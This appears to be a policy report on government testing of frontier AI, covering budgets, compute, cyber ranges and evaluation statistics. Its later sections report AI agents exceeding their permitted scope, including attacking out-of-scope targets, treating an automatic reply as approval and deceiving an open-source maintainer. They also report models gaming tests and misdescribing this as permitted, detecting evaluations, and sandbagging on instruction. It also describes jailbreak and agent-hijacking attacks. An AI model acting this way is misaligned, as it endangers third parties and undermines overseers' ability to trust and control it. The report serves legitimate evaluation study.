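Testers can't try every combination of components. Counting the model itself, there are six to vary. If each has four versions, there are 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 combinations, and 30 trials of each would take 122,880 runs. Changing one component at a time from a starting configuration needs only 1 + (6 × 3) = 19 configurations, or 570 runs. But it can miss a failure that appears only when two components change together, for example when an agent gets both a new tool and a vaguer instruction.

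Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) studies the security of AI models in general. Its Lantern tool helps researchers study attacks on models, and another, Photon, should let them evaluate many models at once. The centre's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that an assessment by hand takes months, while an agency may need to deploy a system within a month. He also said that "we still don't fully understand how AI models make decisions". CAISER works with the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

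| Unit | What it tests | Bearing on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAINS Taskforce (ten laboratories and other agencies) | Advanced models, for weapons, cyber and other national security risks | Direct |
| Mjölnir (Livermore) | Models intended for the energy sector | Slight |
| Stormbreaker (Livermore) | Language models and agents in power systems | Partial: it can test a general model, but only in this setting |
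| STAISYS (Sandia) | AI in simulated energy infrastructure | Slight |
| CAISER (Oak Ridge) | Weaknesses of AI models under attack | Partial: its tools could apply to frontier models |

This work is useful to someone deciding whether to let Heron, the imaginary plant monitor, run a substation, but it would not tell a government whether Heron is safe to sell to everyone. However, a team that has learned to test a grid agent until it fails could use the same methods on a coding agent if it had funding and access to the model.

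### Skill in measurement

NIST has been the US government's measurement institute since 1901. Its AI centre has done respectable work on how tests go wrong, including, according to NIST, published research on cheating in tests of AI agents. An agent cheats when it gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key, and a laboratory that checks only the scores would mistake this for ability. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

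In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent tests, gives the example of an agent asked to book a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake on the way, so testers have to read all the steps. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, so a government can't buy this skill ready-made.

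The UK's AI Security Institute has a longer public record. It had tested more than 30 leading models by July 2026, when its parent department published its annual report (DSIT, 2026). It also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which researchers in other countries use. Its research covers what models tend to do as well as what they can do. According to the institute, it studies misuse, whether safeguards hold, whether models behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and how they influence people.

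The priorities of the American centre, CAISI, are less focused on testing. In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, following the competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The last two clearly involve testing, and following the competition with China involves some. None of the five includes judging whether an American model is safe enough to release.

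### People who have trained frontier models

A reviewer who has trained large models knows things that rarely appear in papers, such as which scoring programs models learn to exploit and which odd results are harmless. This experience would help most in checking claims that training did not reward a model for working against its developers, the kind of claim Apollo Research is checking at OpenAI. A weapons physicist or a statistician could easily read the same training records and miss such a reward.

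The US and UK governments both have some experienced AI researchers in senior posts. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes CAISI as small but with some of the best technical people in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and many of its technical staff come from industry.

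However, the knowledge that recruits bring from industry goes out of date. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. He has tested many models since, but testers don't see the hundreds of failed experiments behind each one. The White House removed a more recent recruit from industry, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he became CAISI's director.

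The national laboratories have trained their own AI models, mostly for science. In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers ran training for a trillion-parameter language model on 3,072 of the processors in Frontier, the laboratory's largest computer, and reached about 32% of the hardware's peak speed. This took serious engineering, but the researchers were measuring speed and did not produce a finished model. The work also gave them no experience of post-training, where much of the dangerous behaviour that worries reviewers can arise.

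### What the American and British testers can spend

Congress gave CAISI "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal year 2026, in a statement that Federal Budget IQ quotes. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for NIST's full funding, gives the same figure. Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI. That is roughly right, since UK AISI gives its budget as £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

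Other counts of US funding give quite different ratios. In its 2027 budget request, NIST put CAISI's existing base at $11 million. Transformer estimates $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan that a federal modernisation fund is paying over two years. Several proposals would raise the figure further.

| Annual money for the American centre | Amount | UK AISI's budget as a multiple |
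|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million | 8.6 |
| Base in NIST's request for 2027 | $11 million | 7.8 |
| 2026, with half of the loan | $15 million | 5.7 |
| House bill to put the centre into law | $20 million | 4.3 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | 3.2 |
| Estimate by the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | $100 million | 0.9 |

The budgets also cover different things. UK AISI funds grants and research on solutions as well as tests, while CAISI can call on national laboratories whose staff the Energy Department pays. The gap in testing capacity is therefore probably smaller than the gap in money, but it is unlikely to disappear.

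Britain's funding is also steadier. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the institute received £240 million in 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at its current rate of spending. Congress funds CAISI one year at a time, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the amount had not risen for three years. Over that time, AI agents went from doing short tasks to doing tasks that last hours, which take more time and money to test.

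NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would put $11 million of an extra $16 million into rapid testing and $5 million into research and published evaluations, partly to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. The centre publishes few of its evaluations, so these reports would cover only part of its work.

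The same request would cut funding for NIST, which houses the centre, by 53.8%, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Much of the cut comes from removing $663 million of one-off projects that Congress had added, and without them it is about 28%. AI was the only programme the administration wanted to increase substantially. NIST's biotechnology programme would lose 35% of its funding but keep its 150 posts. It works mainly on measurement for medicines and manufacturing, but its staff are the biologists AI testers can most easily consult.

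More money doesn't immediately lead to more testing. NIST had $51 million for all its AI work in 2025 but committed only $38 million, leaving about a quarter uncommitted. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026. Agencies can have good reasons for such delays, such as a late budget or a change of administration, but NIST may still need time to use a large increase.

### Staff, pay and clearances

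NIST had 81 posts for all its AI work in 2025 and 93 in 2026, and it requested 127 for 2027. Those numbers include people who write guidelines and do basic research, so CAISI has fewer. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff plus policy and operations teams, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people.

The 34 new posts NIST requested would include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers, two senior specialists in cyber offence and two physical scientists. None of the job titles is for an ethicist or a social scientist. NIST assumes that the time needed for hiring will leave the equivalent of a quarter of the positions empty during the first year.

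Government laboratories have difficulty matching the pay at AI companies. NIST budgeted $143,913 a year for most of the technical posts and $169,279 for the senior ones. Leading AI companies have advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, and usually add shares. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry.

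Tours of duty would bring in recent knowledge of how companies train models, which long-serving officials lack. However, some reviewers would then expect to work for the companies they are reviewing. A waiting period before they return to a developer would reduce this conflict of interest but make the job harder to fill. CAISI was already advertising for AI experts in March 2026 (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

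Most scientists at the national laboratories work for a contractor, not the government, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them, although the Energy Department oversees what the contractors pay. The laboratories can also offer problems and machines that no company has. But many of their jobs require a security clearance, which can take months to get. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers who moved to the United States from abroad.

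There is less evidence on staff losses. Associated Press reports departures from CAISI without giving a number, and the centre has no permanent director. NIST's budget shows that its main research account lost 225 posts between 2025 and 2026, about 8% of the total, while posts in AI rose by 12. That suggests the administration protected AI from the wider cuts. The budget figures don't show whether the centre kept its most experienced people. It has only a few dozen staff, so it could lose an entire speciality if two or three people left.

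### Computing power

The Energy Department owns some of the world's fastest computers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Venado at Los Alamos. Seven laboratories also have separate, smaller AI testbeds, the largest with hundreds of nodes (the individual computers in a cluster). If each node holds four to eight AI chips, such a testbed has somewhere between one and three thousand chips. Teams already use the testbeds for red-teaming, and some of the systems can hold classified data.

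El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD accelerator chips, each capable of nearly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Its peak speed for this work is therefore about 4.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Large training runs usually reach about a third of the peak, as Oak Ridge found on Frontier, which leaves 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A model at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold of President Biden's executive order would take

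10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or about 11 weeks. Livermore could in principle train such a model, but El Capitan would have to stop simulating nuclear weapons while it did so.

AI companies have more computing power, and they use it only for AI. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a single cluster in Memphis, and it later doubled that number. By the same calculation, the enlarged cluster is more than four times as fast as El Capitan, and companies have since built larger ones. Britain is further behind. UK AISI has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 comparable chips and would need about 21 months for the same training run.

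Most evaluations need far less than this. The table gives rough times on 1,000 modern chips and on all of El Capitan for a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The shares of the original training compute are illustrative.

| Evaluation | Operations | 1,000 chips | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training to bring out hidden abilities, at 0.1% of the original | 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.5 days | 2 hours |
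| Heavier retraining, at 1% of the original | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 weeks | 19 hours |
| Training an altered version from the beginning | 10<sup>26</sup> | 9.5 years | 11 weeks |

Testers need almost no computing power of their own to question a model through the developer's servers, but long trials take more. Finishing three million eight-hour trials in 100 days would require running ten thousand copies of a model at once. If one server with eight chips can run 50 copies, that would take 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, which a large testbed could provide.

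Only the work in the last row of the table, finding out what caused a behaviour, requires a machine on the scale of those the companies use. A laboratory might, for example, remove some of the training data, repeat the whole run and check whether the behaviour disappears. One such experiment would occupy El Capitan for most of a season, and a careful answer might require ten experiments. Reviewers can use smaller models instead, but they must then assume that small models behave like large ones, and some worrying abilities appear only in large models.

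The American government has enough computing power for everything short of that, but most of it belongs to the Energy Department. NIST's request included $1.8 million for additional equipment, which would buy about 60 leading chips at $30,000 each. NIST may rent more computing power under other budget headings. The Energy Department makes its testbeds available to other agencies, so CAISI could borrow what it lacks if the laboratories gave it priority.

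### The Genesis Mission and the companies

The laboratories mainly use AI rather than judge it. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and the Energy Department had 297 projects under way by October 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists $159 million in awards for 12 of them, including a digital copy of a fusion device, the design of enzymes, and chips that survive in space. None of these projects is meant to evaluate AI. The 12 awards total nearly 16 times CAISSI's yearly appropriation.

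In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy on sharing information and planning joint projects. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes their earlier work together. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had spent a day trying frontier models on problems from their own fields and recording how well the models did. OpenAI had installed reasoning models on Venado, where staff from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia can use them. It had also worked with Los Alamos on tests of how AI that handles both images and text could help scientists in a biology laboratory.

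On one reading, this is how a government builds expertise. A physicist who uses a model every day learns what it does very well and where it makes things up, and sees failures that a short test would miss. The biology tests are directly relevant to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Venado shows that a company will put a frontier model on a government machine, which matters because fear of theft is a main reason developers give for refusing deeper access.

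On the other reading, the laboratories have become customers of the companies they may have to review. A laboratory that has built its research around a model would set back its own work if it reported that the model was unsafe and the government withdrew it. The laboratories may also become suppliers. Harriet Kung, then acting head of the department's Office of Science, told GovCIO Media & Research that she wanted to understand how companies' models work, partly by giving the companies well-curated training data. Scientists who supplied the data would then be reviewing a product they helped to make.

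Both readings are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence. The account of the OpenAI partnership comes from the company itself, and there is no public case of a laboratory softening a finding to protect a partnership. But the first reading claims more than the arrangements support. OpenAI describes scientists using its models on Venado but does not mention them examining the weights or studying how the company trained the models. Daily use teaches scientists valuable things about how the models behave but very little about training, where the government's expertise is weakest.

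The Pentagon has long had the same conflict, since it both buys weapons and tests them. Congress responded by having an office outside the armed services oversee their tests. The Energy Department could keep its AI reviewers apart from the scientists who depend on the models by giving the reviewers their own budget and managers. It could also ask developers for more in exchange for its data and business, such as letting a small team with security clearances see model weights and training records.

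This question would matter more if Congress moved NIST's centre. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Energy Department, according to Transformer, because the department has national security resources and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The move would give the centre's measurement specialists closer access to weapons scientists and supercomputers. It would also put them in a department that needs the companies' models for its largest AI programme. Keeping the centre in the Commerce Department has a similar drawback, because that department's main job is to promote American business.

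## What government tests of AI safety have found

By late 2026, NIST's centre and UK AISI had published enough results for outsiders to judge their work. Most of the results concern capability, and cyberattack is the best-covered subject because a tester can see whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. A finding has more practical value if it changed what a company released or how the company guarded it. It also makes a stronger case for state laboratories if a private evaluator couldn't have produced it.

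### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find hidden data by exploiting a weakness in one target. Real intruders combine many such steps across several machines, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

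In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the institute couldn't tell how well it could attack the industrial equipment.

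A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It had finished 2 of 10 in the institute's first report on it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some people had rated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equal because they had seen results for the earlier Mythos version. An evaluation can mislead readers if it doesn't record exactly which version the testers used.

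Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and the tests didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the results didn't support any broader claim. Anthropic had already limited the model to selected organisations when announcing it, so the government's result supported that decision but didn't cause it.

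### What ten runs can show

If a model finishes 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be much lower or higher than 30%. Statisticians express this with an exact 95% interval. Its lower end is the success rate *p* at which three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − [(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> + 10*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup> + 45*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>] = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 6.7%.

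Its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> + 10*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup> + 45*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup> + 120*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>7</sup> = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 65%.

| Result | Finished | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
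| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These intervals overlap so much that the testers can't rank the models by finishing rate alone. If two equally able models had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time by chance. The number of steps completed gives some further evidence. The testers would need about 80 runs to measure a rate near 30% to within ten percentage points.

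Three successes in ten are still enough for some decisions, because they prove that the ability exists and an attacker can usually try again. Even if the true success rate is only 6.7%, ten independent attempts would have a 50% chance of at least one success. A government can reasonably use such a result to warn the owners of weak networks, ask the developer for stronger safeguards before a wide release, or pay for harder tests. It shouldn't use the result to declare one model safer than another or to estimate how many real attacks will succeed. Ten failures wouldn't justify approval either, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, using the one-sided bound behind the rule of three.

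### A network with no planted weakness

The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planned for a model to find. UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, without a planned route, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

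Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 74% to 100%, so 12 runs are enough to show that it usually succeeds. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

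Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but nobody responded to the attack, and one security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The testers had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The institute's review had missed this. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence that they can get in.

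The NCSC changed its advice, telling organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test didn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. There is no sign that the result changed a release. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating after its own investigation, described in its *Path to Astra*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before UK AISI published its findings.

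A private evaluator can do similar work. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges but left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved. Neither model solved any at the top level. These failures limit what can be concluded from the perfect record on Zero Energy. The state's distinctive contribution was the NCSC, which could review the simulated defences before the test and issue national advice with the result.

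### How fast these abilities grow

UK AISI also tracks progress with a collection of shorter hacking tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months.

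Doubling every eight months would increase the length from 16 minutes to 45 in a year, a factor of about 2.8. Doubling every 4.7 months would increase it by a factor of 5.9, to about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

UK AISI acknowledges weaknesses in this measure. Human experts had completed only a little over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and the institute estimated how long the rest would take. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the collection can no longer show how much better a new model is. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, which supports the estimate of the trend before Mythos Preview. Results from the nonprofit METR imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, a related skill.

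The UK's AI Security Institute uses the same tasks to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. The institute warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps. If the gap stays about this size, though, defenders have less than a year before people can run a similar model without the safeguards on a company's servers. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects the abilities shown on Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027.

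### CAISI on DeepSeek

The best-known evaluation by the American centre, CAISI, also concerned Chinese models. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their published weights. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

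The models differed more on security. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, an attack in which an agent comes across malicious instructions while doing an ordinary task for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's training to refuse, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also scored the models' political statements, which concerns values more than safety.

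A gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be due to chance in any sample of reasonable size. But a developer can train its model to resist a well-known jailbreak while leaving it vulnerable to a new one. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, although the time it took to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. CAISI's test shows that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse with familiar methods, but not that the American models would withstand a skilled attacker.

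DeepSeek had already published the weights, so the evaluation couldn't delay a release. It was mainly useful to companies and agencies choosing a model. Private researchers could have done the evaluation, and some had done part of it. In January 2025 a team at Cisco reported that DeepSeek's R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. CAISI's evaluation was broader and compared DeepSeek with American models. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

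### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI staff looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. They found two new ones, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first they thought other protections would stop an attacker from using either flaw. But when they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, they got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

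OpenAI says that its work with the two government bodies strengthened its safeguards, though it had an interest in presenting the partnership favorably. Still, it admits that outsiders found a serious flaw in a product already on sale. Commercial security firms do this kind of work every day, and one with the same access might have found the same flaws. But CAISI's team had a less common combination of expertise in ordinary computer security and the newer weaknesses of AI agents.

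### Nuclear and chemical knowledge

The clearest case of a safeguard that needed the government's help is the nuclear-risk classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. This program reads conversations with Claude and separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or history. The NNSA began testing Claude itself in 2024, then gave Anthropic a list of signs of nuclear risk, written so that engineers without security clearances could use it. Anthropic used the list to write a few hundred artificial conversations and tested the classifier on them.

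In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. If the test had included 150 harmless conversations, the true false alarm rate could still have been 2%, which would mean 200,000 false alarms a day for a product with ten million conversations a day. Anthropic saw more false alarms in real use, for example when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. It dealt with these by having a second process look at the flagged conversations together.

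Anthropic deployed the classifier on Claude, so the government's knowledge changed a safeguard. A private evaluator could have built the classifier but couldn't legally have known which details mattered most. Outsiders cannot check the list or what the NNSA found when it questioned the model.

Scale, a company, produced the chemistry benchmark DualChem for the government. It has 600 questions. If a model answered half of them correctly, the 95% interval would be about four percentage points either way, far narrower than for ten runs on a cyber range. But answering a question is a much smaller task than carrying out an attack. A high score would show that a model can correctly answer questions about dangerous chemistry, but not whether its answers would help a person with little training make anything. Finding that out would take a slower and more expensive study, and an agency could use a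 sudden rise in scores to decide which models need one.

### What agents did on the live internet

Tests of propensity are newer, and UK AISI's most important evidence came from an accident. In July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking, to see the models' full ability.

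On 28 July, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Its *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive one of its maintainers, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

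Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, with an exact confidence interval of 10% to 36%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents used. The conditions were also unusual. In some runs the testers had written the task wrongly, and the agent concluded that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, although OpenAI (2026) notes that their instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't.

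These runs show that a frontier model can deceive a real stranger in pursuit of a goal without anyone asking it to. According to Scientific American, the institute called this its clearest example of such conduct. The runs don't provide a usable estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use, where filters are on and tasks are usually possible. The institute couldn't say for certain when the agent knew that its actions were real.

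The incident changed laboratories' testing methods more than companies' products. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI began to restrict internet access and monitor agents while they run. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, safeguards and monitoring with outside testers. Private evaluators saw the same behaviour that summer. During one of Irregular's tests, a mistake left models connected to the internet, and one broke into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's.

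### A test built from the incident

UK AISI used what it had learned to design an experiment that gave models difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment, where they could also attack software projects unrelated to the task. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it in these simulations with the cyber classifiers off. The model carried out a complete attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

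The institute then rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside that scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company that lets an agent work alone overnight might give it a similar reply.

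OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

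Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI's coding tasks resemble everyday work, while the institute chose very hard problems with a tempting way around them. Training after the summer's incidents may also have taught Astra to behave well in situations like those but not in others. Within a week of launch, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which of its tests it had built after training, and added that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. A buyer who had read only the launch announcement would have had a much more favorable picture of Astra than one who had also read the institute's findings.

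OpenAI mentioned the outside tests in its system card but still released the model, relying partly on the cyber safeguards that the institute had switched off. It also began monitoring the public version for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, but it says it did this because of its experience using Astra internally. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) says that the cyber safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The findings are still a good reason to require those safeguards and to ask what happens if they fail.

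A private evaluator with the same early access could have built a similar test, since the summer's incidents were public. UK AISI also had its own transcripts. It used them again for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), in which it tested models in 100 scenarios with a simulator in place of the internet. The testers could read the models' full reasoning, which helps distinguish a misunderstanding from a deliberate choice.

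Asking the models what they did is less useful. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. When it questioned the models afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases and often described it as permitted, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The automatic monitor that looked for cheating may also have missed some cases.

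### Models that recognise the test

The main doubt about the September result is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial, which UK AISI calls simulation awareness. If so, it may have behaved better to look safe, or attacked more freely because it concluded that nobody would get hurt. The July incident weakens the second explanation somewhat, because the actions there had real targets, but the institute couldn't be sure what that agent believed either.

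In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

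Some tests ask a model whether it is being tested. Anthropic has also looked at how often models consider this without being asked. In 2025 it found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. In April 2026 it reported signs that Mythos Preview had considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, often without writing it down. Anthropic found these signs by examining the network's internal activity, which most outside testers can't do. The two rates come from different methods, so they don't show a trend, but they suggest that a laboratory that counts only written remarks will underestimate how often models suspect a test.

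Written remarks may also become rarer. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed the model to underperform in tests without being noticed, it succeeded. That experiment shows that the model can do this, but provides little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted.

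### Too little time and effort

A test can also miss an ability because the testers didn't bring it out. In January 2025 the American centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that existing hijacking attacks had succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks that the centre developed with British colleagues succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. A laboratory that tried only the existing attacks would have falsely reassured users.

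Token limits have a similar effect. UK AISI limits each of its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, and says the limit understates what they can do. On its cyber ranges, it allows 100 million tokens, and models were still improving when they reached that limit. A low limit is fine for tracking progress, but relying on it to decide whether to release a model could be dangerous, because a determined attacker can use more tokens.

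Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct. In 2025 UK AISI ran a game in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models using ten methods. Questioning the models from outside worked badly once they had learned to imitate weaker ones. Training a suspect model a little on correct answers usually brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that weren't hiding anything, so the second team could misidentify them. This method requires permission to retrain the model, which government testers don't always get.

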